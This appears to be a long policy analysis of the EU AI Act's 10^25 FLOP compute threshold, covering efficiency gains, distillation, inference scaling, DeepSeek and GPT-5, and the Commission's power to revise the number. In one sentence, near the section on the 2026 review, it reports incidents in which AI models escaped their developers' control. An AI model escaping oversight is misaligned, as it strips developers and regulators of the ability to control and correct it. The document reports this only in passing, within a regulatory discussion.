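Bruegel expected high compliance costs, especially for smaller companies, and thought that strict rules for large models might keep small developers in a niche below the threshold, far from the frontier. In a 2024 report for the Commission on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, cited the additional requirements for general-purpose models as an example of precautionary rules that hinder innovation. On 3 July 2025, the heads of 46 companies asked the EU in a letter to "stop the clock" on the Act. Their letter was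 about the law's timing, though, and a higher threshold would have addressed only part of the complaint. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, dispute industry's claim that the rules for general-purpose models were not ready.

Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold spares small companies by design, because a company that crosses it has just spent millions of dollars on chips. They expect this protection to weaken as computing becomes cheaper and algorithms improve. Less well-resourced developers may then come within the threshold, they write, and the rules will burden them more heavily and cost more to enforce.

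If a large part of the compliance cost is fixed, over-inclusion hardly affects the leading companies and falls mainly on developers just above 10^25 FLOP, whose models are the least likely to need the attention. Suppose that evaluating a model, documenting the tests and securing the system cost $1 million whatever the model's size (an invented figure). That would add 7% to the $14 million chip rental for a model at the threshold, but only about 0.14% to the $700 million that a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need at the same prices.

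How much of the cost is fixed depends partly on how the duties are applied. Heim and Koessler want most safeguards to depend on the results of a model's evaluations. They read the Act as allowing this, since the code of practice can set different requirements for different levels of risk. On that reading, the provider of a weak model would pay for the evaluations but could drop most of the safeguards.

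Providers can also reuse their safety work. The third draft of the code, from March 2025, introduced "safely derived models", for which a provider need not repeat the code's safety and security measures. The industry position paper describes the conditions. The original model must have gone through the code's full risk process and be on the market without unresolved safety flaws. The new model must be made from it by a method such as fine-tuning or distillation, and must score no higher than the original on leading tests of general capability. The provider must also not foresee any new way for the new model to cause systemic harm. The final code kept a version of this rule for "similarly safe or safer models".

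The position paper argued that the new model should have to score no higher in only a majority of the relevant categories, rather than on every benchmark as the draft required. This matters because a company that fine-tunes a model usually wants it to get better at something. Reuse also helps some companies much more than others. OpenAI has eight models on Epoch's list and can carry work over from one to the next, but a company with its first model above the threshold has nothing to carry over. The rule therefore reduces the burden from the growing number of models, but does little for the newcomers that Clark had in mind.

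A newcomer with a weak model can still contest the classification, though it has to carry out the duties in the meantime.

The Commission removed one source of over-inclusion when it dropped the draft rule for companies whose modifications take another developer's model over the threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* had objected that the rule could catch a small company after a minor change, and that companies might avoid small safety improvements to stay below the threshold.

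The AI Office's capacity may be the tighter limit. Epoch AI concluded from its projections that a regulator with a fixed threshold would need to either greatly expand its capacity or raise the threshold within a few years. Bruegel had already expected the Office to start with limited resources. In October 2026, two months after the Commission's enforcement powers began, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within the EU that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. According to Arab48, Henna Virkkunen maintained that the EU had the tools it needed and pointed to the advice of the 60-member scientific panel. If the Office is short of staff, the time it spends on overtaken models leaves less for new ones, so the public bears part of the burden of over-inclusion.

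## The prediction that it would miss capable models

The opposite forecast was that 10^25 FLOP would prove too high. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm, Cohere For AI, made the fullest case for it in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). The essay calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker expected that as small models improved, some that regulators ought to audit would escape because they fell below the threshold. She posted the essay on 8 July 2024, about three weeks before the Act entered into force.

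Hacker had said the EU's threshold was too high from the start, and Kutterer had expected it to gradually become less useful. Hooker held both views. She pointed out that only a handful of models would initially meet it, although models far below it already produced toxic text and leaked private data they had memorised.

Her main evidence came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly downloadable models. The best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters.

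These comparisons are about size, but the Act counts compute, which also depends on the amount of training data. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. By the Commission's formula, a model with 180 billion parameters reaches that total after only 670 billion tokens, so a small model can beat a much larger one that took no more compute to train. The beaten models were also not the leaders of the field. The leaderboard shows that small models improved very quickly, but not that they matched GPT-4.

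Hooker also doubted that anyone could choose the right threshold. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's error in guessing the next word falls as compute grows. They are much worse at predicting when a particular ability will appear, and many of their formulas are based on fewer than a hundred models. Code generation has followed a fairly regular curve, while other abilities have improved erratically.

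Hooker proposed replacing the fixed number with a yearly ranking. Regulators would score models on an index that combined compute with tests for the risks they cared about, and then audit the top 5 to 10%. The EU already uses a relative threshold for the risk of poverty, set at 60% of median disposable income. Cohere took up the idea of a moving threshold in its advice to policymakers. A ranking would always give regulators some models to audit, but it would drop a model once enough others had overtaken it, even if it was as dangerous as before. That fits poorly with Hooker's concern about harms from small models.

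### The reply that compute is only a first filter

Heim and Koessler answered in August 2024 that Hooker had raised relevant problems but misjudged what the thresholds were for. They accepted that compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but none of these links is tight. They therefore wanted to use compute only as a first filter before closer evaluation. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give compute the same limited role and call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk".

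Regulators use such filters elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union.

Examining the models above the threshold can reveal that some are weak, but a filter at that level leaves out strong models below it. The reply therefore works better against Clark's worry about too many models than against Hooker's worry about missed ones. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only after someone has noticed it.

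Better algorithms let a developer cut compute without weakening the model, but Heim and Koessler regard that as natural progress, not circumvention. Their distinction is a good defence against the charge that companies can game the threshold, but a capable model below it carries the same risk whether its developer was evading the law or had better methods.

They also considered "effective compute", which adjusts the count for efficiency, but advised regulators not to use it yet. Researchers disagree about how to measure it, and outsiders would need the developer's confidential information to check it.

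Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of the approach from when GPT-4 was current, observed that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. This supported the expectation that the threshold would catch the strongest models. The pattern could break if developers trained models more efficiently, trained them on the outputs of stronger models, or had them use more computation when people run them.

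### Cheaper training for the same capability

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers find ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. The Act's cumulative count totals the operations a developer performed and does not adjust for efficiency, so a more efficient run has a lower total even if the model is just as capable.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a constant factor each year, then after *t* years at a rate *g* the amount needed is:

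C(t) = 10^25 / g^t

The table applies this to a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
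| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer in 2026 could match a top-tier 2023 model trained at the threshold with less than a twenty-fifth of the compute. If it falls by a factor of 6, the developer would need less than 10^23 FLOP, the level the Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model, and on the compute indicator alone would owe none of the Act's duties for such models. The compute needed would drop below that level after about two and a half years at the faster rate and a little over four years at the slower one.

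### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60

The figure of about 3 comes from earlier work by Anson Ho and others on pre-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives their result as 2.83 times a year, so the compute needed halves every eight months. At about that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times, also from a 2024 study.

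The central estimate of 6 is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. Models in the same family share methods and data, so *k* was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families. It averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6 a year.

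The result depends heavily on *k*, which was estimated from three families of four models each. The yearly gain is 4 times with the value from LLaMA 2 and 20 times with the value from LLaMA 3.1. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50 times. They are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value but found no good reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9 times.

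MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the highest figures in December 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match a level of capability falls after someone first reaches it. Its highest result is the 60× per year in the title, and the median of its fitted trends is 16× per year. The author expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

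Catch-up progress is the right measure of how soon others can match the models of 2023 from below the threshold. In a discussion of the post, its author and Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, agreed that 3 times a year is too low an estimate of catch-up progress. That estimate covers pre-training but leaves out the gains from later stages.

Benchmark-based estimates may instead overstate how much less training compute newer models need. Developers may tune newer models more closely to the tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also reason more before they answer, so part of the apparent reduction in training compute may be offset by extra computation at the time of use.

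There is another reason to be cautious about the high rates in the table. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell 60-fold a year for three years, one A100 chip at top speed would need less than two days to match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP. At 16-fold a year, it would need about three months. Nobody is known to have come close to either. However, the MIRI forecast covered one year, and the compute needed for some capabilities could fall very quickly over a short period even if the average rate were much lower.

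Even the lower rates may not apply to small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale, so a method that saves a lot of compute at 10^25 FLOP may save much less at 10^23. If so, the table's smallest numbers are too small, because they are based on the assumption that the savings are the same at every scale. Ho and colleagues also make this assumption because they lack the data to test it.

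Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but that changing some of the assumptions could shift certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms. Whether the gain comes from data or algorithms hardly matters for the threshold, except that stronger models may have produced some of the better data.

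On this evidence, 3 times a year is a cautious assumption for the rate of catch-up progress, and 6 times a year is a reasonable central one. The lower rate is enough to support the critics' argument. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would have dropped below 10^25 FLOP in about November 2023, a few weeks before the negotiators agreed on the threshold.

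### Training on the outputs of stronger models

*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes how a developer could use distillation to produce a student model nearly as capable as its parent with less than 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists distillation among the ways to stay below thresholds.

When a parent model generates private training data for a student, the Act counts the compute used to generate the data but not the compute used to train the parent. If a parent with 100 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens for its student, generating them takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the threshold. The parent's training, which made the data valuable, may have taken a thousand times as much compute.

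Distillation adds to the efficiency gains in the table. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data because a student model's own training compute is only part of what produced its abilities.

On the scale of Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scores 1.66, slightly above the original GPT-4. OpenAI's o4-mini and the full-sized o3 differ by 0.04 points, or about a month of progress for leading models at the time. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either mini model, and outsiders do not know how much either one relied on distillation. If o4-mini took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, the presumption missed a model very close to the frontier.

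Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it is better suited to following the leading models than to overtaking them. When the parent model is on the EU market and above the threshold, its provider has already had to study the risks of very similar capabilities. But that duty does not bind another company that trains a student model on the parent's outputs, and the provider's study gives no protection if the student's developer publishes the parameters without the parent's safeguards.

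Fenwick doubts that distillation would work as a legal strategy, because Article 51(1)(a) also allows regulators to identify high-impact capabilities with benchmarks and other tools. Fenwick reads the article correctly, but for now providers have to notify the Commission only when a model exceeds the compute threshold.

### Compute spent when a model is used

A model can also improve its answers by using more compute during inference, when the trained model is run. It may reason at length before it replies, or produce many answers and choose the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that this "threatens to break" the training-compute threshold approach.

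Ord starts from research in which ten times as much inference compute often helped about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training compute. His rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference is worth a 10^0.7-fold (roughly fivefold) increase in pre-training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, if given 27 times the usual inference, and like one trained with about 10^27 FLOP if given 10,000 times the usual inference.

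Under the Act, compute used for reasoning counts towards the total if the reasoning produces private training material, but not if a customer pays for the same reasoning after release. Ord also distinguishes inference during training from inference at deployment, and thinks that only inference at deployment seriously undermines the thresholds.

Heim and Koessler had expected less from methods that improve a model after pre-training. They cited an estimate that these methods improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At 20 times, a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^25 FLOP, the Act's threshold. But they pointed out that developers can apply the same methods to larger models, sometimes with better results. They therefore doubted that a small model would outperform models trained with orders of magnitude more compute, and suggested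 that a regulator could set its threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin.

The prediction depends largely on how far extra inference compute keeps improving results. Ord concedes that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more compute adds almost nothing, and that a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But he also reports that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini and saw no plateau. The benefits also vary by task, and are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long time to do the task.

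Inference also uses compute on every task, so a model that needs a hundred times as much can handle only a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips. Ord argues that this makes stolen or openly published models less dangerous, because whoever runs them must pay for the inference. A dangerous capability that depends on heavy inference is therefore less likely to spread widely at once, although one well-funded attacker could still use it.

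Adding deployment inference to the Act's total would not easily fix the threshold. The same model would be above it for customers who paid for long reasoning and below it for others, and the provider could not know the total in advance. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to make good use of extra inference. Regulators would then have to decide which models meet that description.

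### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The best-known model below the threshold is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 with openly downloadable parameters. It is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold and less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. The equation of Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the score such a run would reach. Compared with GPT-4, the smaller amount of compute lowers the score by about 0.31 points, while 21 months of better methods add about 0.52. The result is 1.81, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 and clearly above GPT-4's 1.60. This is a calculation from average trends, not a test of the model, but it shows that a model with a third of the threshold's compute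 could surpass GPT-4 in 2024 without an exceptional breakthrough.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason before answering, and claimed results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. R1 would have crossed the threshold only if the further training had used at least 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as V3's pre-training. The largest ordinary case of fine-tuning known to Heim and Koessler used 14% as much compute as pre-training, so R1 was very probably below the threshold.

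R1 is the strongest known evidence that the threshold can miss a model near the frontier, and its release led the Commission to re-examine the threshold. But DeepSeek compared R1 with other models only on reasoning tasks, and a model that matches a leading one in mathematics may be weaker elsewhere. R1 also combined two of the mechanisms, efficient training and long reasoning at the time of use, so one cannot tell from R1 how much each contributed.

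### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI judged that it had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Compute alone would have produced a gain of that size only with about 28 times as much compute. Part of the gain comes from the reasoning GPT-5 does before answering, since its score is for the high-effort setting and GPT-4.5 does not reason in this way.

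GPT-5 is a clear exception to the pattern that the best model is the one with the most training compute. It scored higher than Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier after the largest training run then known.

Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 may still have taken more than 10^25 FLOP, which would put it above the EU's threshold. A threshold set at a fiftieth of the largest training run only has to separate the leading models from the rest, so it can work even if ranking models by compute produces considerable errors. GPT-5 would be a much greater problem for a threshold close to the largest run, such as the 10^26 FLOP that industry had requested.

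### Open models in 2026

DeepSeek-V3 was well below the threshold. A model of the same size would need 45 trillion training tokens to reach it, three times as many as V3 used. But a successor with twice as many active parameters and twice as much data would take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and come under the presumption. Developers of open models could therefore pass the threshold through ordinary growth in model size and data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer starting from V3 would pass the threshold in about eight months.

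Epoch AI's public list has no compute figures for the strongest open models of 2026, and high benchmark scores do not show whether a model is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If these models are below it, their providers do not have to document their compute. The models most relevant to Hooker's forecast are therefore among the hardest to check.

### The frontier of 2023 and the frontier of today

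Critics of the threshold made two claims that need different evidence: that models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would match the best models of 2023, and that they would match the best models of their own time.

The first prediction has very probably come true. The largest known model of 2023, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so matching it from just below the threshold requires a fivefold gain in efficiency. That takes about eighteen months if efficiency improves threefold a year and eleven months if it improves sixfold, so it should have been possible by mid-2025 at the latest. The DeepSeek models fit this estimate. Llama 3 70B, which is also below the threshold, fits it too. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method, the model scored like one trained with about GPT-4's compute, though a single result like this is weak evidence.

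Nobody has shown that the second claim holds for a model that led the field across a broad range of tasks. Better algorithms alone do not produce such a model, because the leading companies use them too and have far more compute. Matching Grok 4 with 10^25 FLOP would require algorithms fifty times as efficient as those xAI used. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, that takes about three and a half years, and at a factor of 6 it takes a little over two. Even at MIRI's median estimate of 16, it takes seventeen months, and by then the leading companies will have better models. To reach the frontier from below the threshold, a developer needs an advantage that the leaders lack, a very good parent model to learn from, or a great deal of inference compute.

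R1 came close to the leading models on reasoning, and o4-mini may have done so more generally. Both cases suggest that a model below the threshold can be a few months behind the leaders in some areas, much closer than its training compute would indicate. The Act does not specify how far behind the leaders a model can be and still qualify as a systemic-risk model, so it is unclear whether missing such a model counts as an error.

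The seriousness of the first claim depends on the law's purpose. If the Act is meant to cover the most advanced models at any given time, it does not need to catch a model that only equals GPT-4. If it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has been growing less effective since the year it was chosen. However, Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a regulator might have to lower the threshold. If defences improve, the same capability does less harm, and the threshold can fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise.

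Hooker's wider prediction, that the threshold would fail to reduce risk, is harder to judge. Confirming it would require evidence that a model caused harm, was not subject to the stricter duties, and would have been safer under them. No such case is publicly known, and the Commission can enforce those duties only from August 2026.

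## The Commission's power to change the threshold and its use so far

Both predictions assume a fixed threshold, but the legislators expected it to change. Recital 111 calls 10^25 FLOP an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted over time, and Article 51(3) lets the Commission adjust it without new legislation. The Commission has been discussing a change since at least spring 2025, but no draft is publicly known as of late November 2026.

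### What Article 51(3) covers

To change the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the Commission would adopt a delegated act, a measure by which it amends or supplements a law using a power the legislators have given it. The EU treaties limit such acts to a law's non-essential elements. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can use them to amend the thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" and to supplement benchmarks and indicators.

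Only paragraph 2 contains a number, so it is unclear what amending a "threshold" in paragraph 1 would mean. On the safest reading, the Commission can replace 10^25 with another figure and set the tests for whether a model has high-impact capabilities.

The article ties any change to technological developments and gives two examples. Algorithmic improvements let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers afford 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the tier is meant for the leading developers. The stated purpose, that thresholds should "reflect the state of the art", favours raising the number as the leading models grow. But under Recital 111, thresholds should also be strong predictors of capability and systemic risk, so the Commission could argue for lowering the number too.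 Neither text mentions relief for European companies, which some governments have reportedly given as a reason for a higher threshold.

Whether the Commission has to act depends on the wording of Article 51(3), under which it "shall adopt delegated acts ... when necessary". Out-Law reads this as a statutory duty. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, uses different wording in two other provisions. Under the new Article 30(2), the Commission "is empowered" to amend a list of product codes, which leaves the choice to the Commission. Under the new Article 2(13), it "shall adopt" certain delegated acts by 2 August 2027, which is a duty with a deadline. Article 51(3) also uses "shall" but sets no deadline, and the Commission judges in the first instance when a change is necessary.

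The missing deadline makes the duty hard to enforce. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the EU's General Court held that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but in that case the Commission had missed a deadline set by the legislators. A government that sued over the compute threshold would first have to persuade the judges that 10^25 no longer reflects the state of the art. That would be easier to argue now than in 2024, because the threshold is now a fiftieth of the largest known training run. If the government won, the court would rule only that the Commission had to act, and the government would have no say in the new threshold.

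### How a delegated act takes effect

The Commission consults experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council once it has adopted one. Under Article 97(6), they then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three months. An objection from either blocks the act, but neither can amend it. The act enters into force if neither objects within the period, or earlier if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

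Blocking a change is difficult because, under the treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. A few governments could not stop the Commission from raising or lowering the threshold. France and Germany, for example, could not block a lower threshold on their own.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power. Otherwise it lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and is then renewed automatically for another five, unless one of them opposes the renewal. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, so by about the end of October 2028.

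A delegated act sits between two other ways of changing the rule.

| Instrument | Who decides | What it can change | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised guidelines | The Commission | How it expects providers to count compute | No objection period |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | The number, and the benchmarks and indicators | Normally three to six months after adoption |
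| Amending regulation | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Anything in the Act | About eight months for the 2026 Omnibus |

Guidelines are the Commission's quickest instrument. They cannot change the 10^25 figure, but they can change which models exceed it. If the Commission decided that a distilled model's compute total should include the compute used to train the model it was distilled from, many small models would enter the systemic-risk tier. Since July 2026, the Commission has had to involve the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, when it issues guidelines under Article 96(1).

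### The review in 2025

France's government was the first known to have asked for a new threshold. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) describes a document that France prepared for the Commission, dated 20 January 2025. In it, France called for an urgent review of the threshold, criteria and indicators for systemic-risk models, to be finished before the duties began on 2 August. DeepSeek released its R1 model also on 20 January, so France is very unlikely to have been reacting to it.

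The timetable was tight. The Commission would have had to adopt the act by 2 February, thirteen days after the document's date, to allow a full six-month objection period, or by 2 May to allow the ordinary three months. The document also called for a "legislative pause" in which the EU would leave its laws unchanged and concentrate on applying them. A delegated act was compatible with that pause because it would have changed the threshold without reopening the Act.

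In March 2025 the Commission said that the AI Office planned to clarify how it would classify systemic-risk models, with help from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Out-Law reported that spring that DeepSeek's rise had prompted discussions about the threshold. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier saw two problems, that many models were above the threshold and that capable models were below it. Raising the threshold would have eased the first problem but worsened the second, for which Regnier pointed to designation as the remedy. He said the AI Office was consulting scientists, industry and civil society about what to do.

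Out-Law wrote that a higher threshold would fit Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's promise to "cut red tape", while a lower one would acknowledge DeepSeek's achievement. It also said the Commission was highly likely to consider a mainstream app such as DeepSeek's for designation, whatever its compute.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 30 July, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that the Commission would inform governments of its plan at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Mistral AI was the only local developer then known to be above the threshold, although others may have hoped to grow without facing the stricter rules.

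Yoshua Bengio, whom the Commission later appointed to its scientific panel, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already allows a provider to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, so a new mechanism would have to add something, such as a simpler test or a second chance for a model that has since fallen behind. Bengio's position differs from that of the two governments because a rebuttal removes the presumption only after someone has looked at the model's capabilities, while a higher threshold removes it for every model below the new line.

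Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification of digital law. It had a practical reason, since it could change the threshold by itself, whereas Parliament and Council could bargain over anything in the simplification package. The Omnibus it proposed on 19 November 2025 did not include the threshold. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal had missed the chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold".

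### The review in 2026

An internal Commission note from early February 2026 ranked the secondary legislation the Act still needed, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays a report by MLex. The top priority was procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models, including safeguards and fines. The review of the compute threshold was also a priority. The Commission had "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk, along with energy reporting and codes of practice, but it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026.

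This order of work affects what a review can achieve, because a new number only changes the size of the tier. Officials need criteria and tests to tell a strong model from a weak one trained with similar compute, and the note put off the criteria. The choice is understandable, since the office was about to start enforcing the law and the number is far easier to change.

The threshold stayed at 10^25 FLOP. On 9 April 2026, four months before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update. He saw the threshold as an early test of whether the Act could adapt to the market while staying predictable enough for companies to plan.

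The Omnibus became law that summer as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council adopted its decision on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. It does not amend Articles 51 to 55, so Article 51, which contains the threshold, is unchanged. The legislators did amend parts of Article 97, which governs the delegation, and added two new powers for matters unrelated to general-purpose models. They kept Article 51(3) in the list of delegated powers, which left the decision on the threshold with the Commission.

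Three advisory bodies met in November 2026, including the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on 16 November and the AI Board on 18 November. Uuk's summaries of these two meetings do not mention the threshold. They report that both bodies received a review of technological developments, and that the Forum's review covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

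The scientific panel would be the natural source of advice on the number. It met in Brussels on 23 November, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists what its members discussed:

- evaluations;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

The threshold is not on the list, but the AI Office invited members to suggest topics for future work, so a member could still raise it. The work on evaluations might also produce the benchmarks that Article 51(3) provides for, but the Commission has not said this is its aim.

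By the autumn, incidents in which models escaped their developers' control had drawn attention away from the spring's debate about an outdated threshold. The panel contributed questions to the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked for full enforcement. It also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, for instance about compute use, and any compute threshold depends on such checks.

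The grace period for models that were on the EU market before August 2025 ends on 2 August 2027. Many of those above 10^25 FLOP are now well behind the leading models. If the Commission wanted to free them from the systemic-risk rules before their providers have to comply, it would have to adopt a delegated act by about 2 February 2027 to allow for a six-month objection period, unless it could count on early clearance. The AI Board is not due to meet again until early March.

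### The Joint Research Centre's studies

The most substantial expert work on alternatives came through the Commission's own Joint Research Centre (2025). Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Centre worked closely with the AI Office to run a pool of outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. It published six studies in October 2025, but some of the work had already informed the July 2025 guidelines. The studies are external and do not necessarily express the Commission's position.

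Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote the study on compute in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Its co-authors include Lennart Heim, who had made the general case for compute thresholds with Leonie Koessler, and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI. Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend that providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, and call for clearer guidance on how certain a provider must be that its model will exceed the threshold. They also argue that the threshold must be updated to remain effective, and propose regular review periods with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Article 51(3) sets no review period, but the Commission could adopt one in practice without changing the law.

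*A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, another study in the series, describes how regulators could classify a model by its test results:

1. An expert group picks a varied set of benchmarks. The examples are MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), MATH-level-5 (hard competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).
2. A statistical method called principal component analysis gives each benchmark a weight. It looks for the combination of scores that best captures how models differ from one another.
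3. The regulator chooses a reference model, on legal, policy and risk grounds, and its weighted score serves as the threshold.
4. The experts revise the method every six months.

With invented weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, a reference model scoring 80, 60, 70 and 90 on the four tests would set the threshold at 74. A new model scoring 84, 56, 80 and 92 would reach 76.4 and enter the tier, although it is weaker at science.

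The standard would stay fixed if the same reference model were kept for years, but it would move with the frontier if the reference were taken from the current leading models.

A further study deals with reach, the number of people who use a model. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a technical framework for measuring and reporting it. User numbers are already among the criteria for designation, and under Recital 111 thresholds could take them into account. A reach indicator would identify a popular model of middling ability that compute and capability tests would miss, such as a cheap chatbot with a hundred million users, but it would not identify a dangerous model that few people use.

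### Five options and three models

The two earlier test cases and a third hypothetical model show how the options differ. The weak model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and is far behind the leading models. The efficient model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and performs about as well as those models. The frontier model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as the largest known training run.

No compute threshold can classify the first two models correctly, because the weak model used four times as much compute as the efficient one. Any threshold low enough to cover the efficient model also covers the weak one. Every threshold under discussion covers the frontier model.

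| Option | Weak model | Efficient model | Frontier model | Is a delegated act enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^25 | Covered unless exempted | Missed unless designated | Covered | None needed |
| Raise to 10^26 | Released | Missed unless designated | Covered | Yes |
| A tenth of the largest run | Released | Missed unless designated | Covered | Yes for a number, doubtful for a formula |
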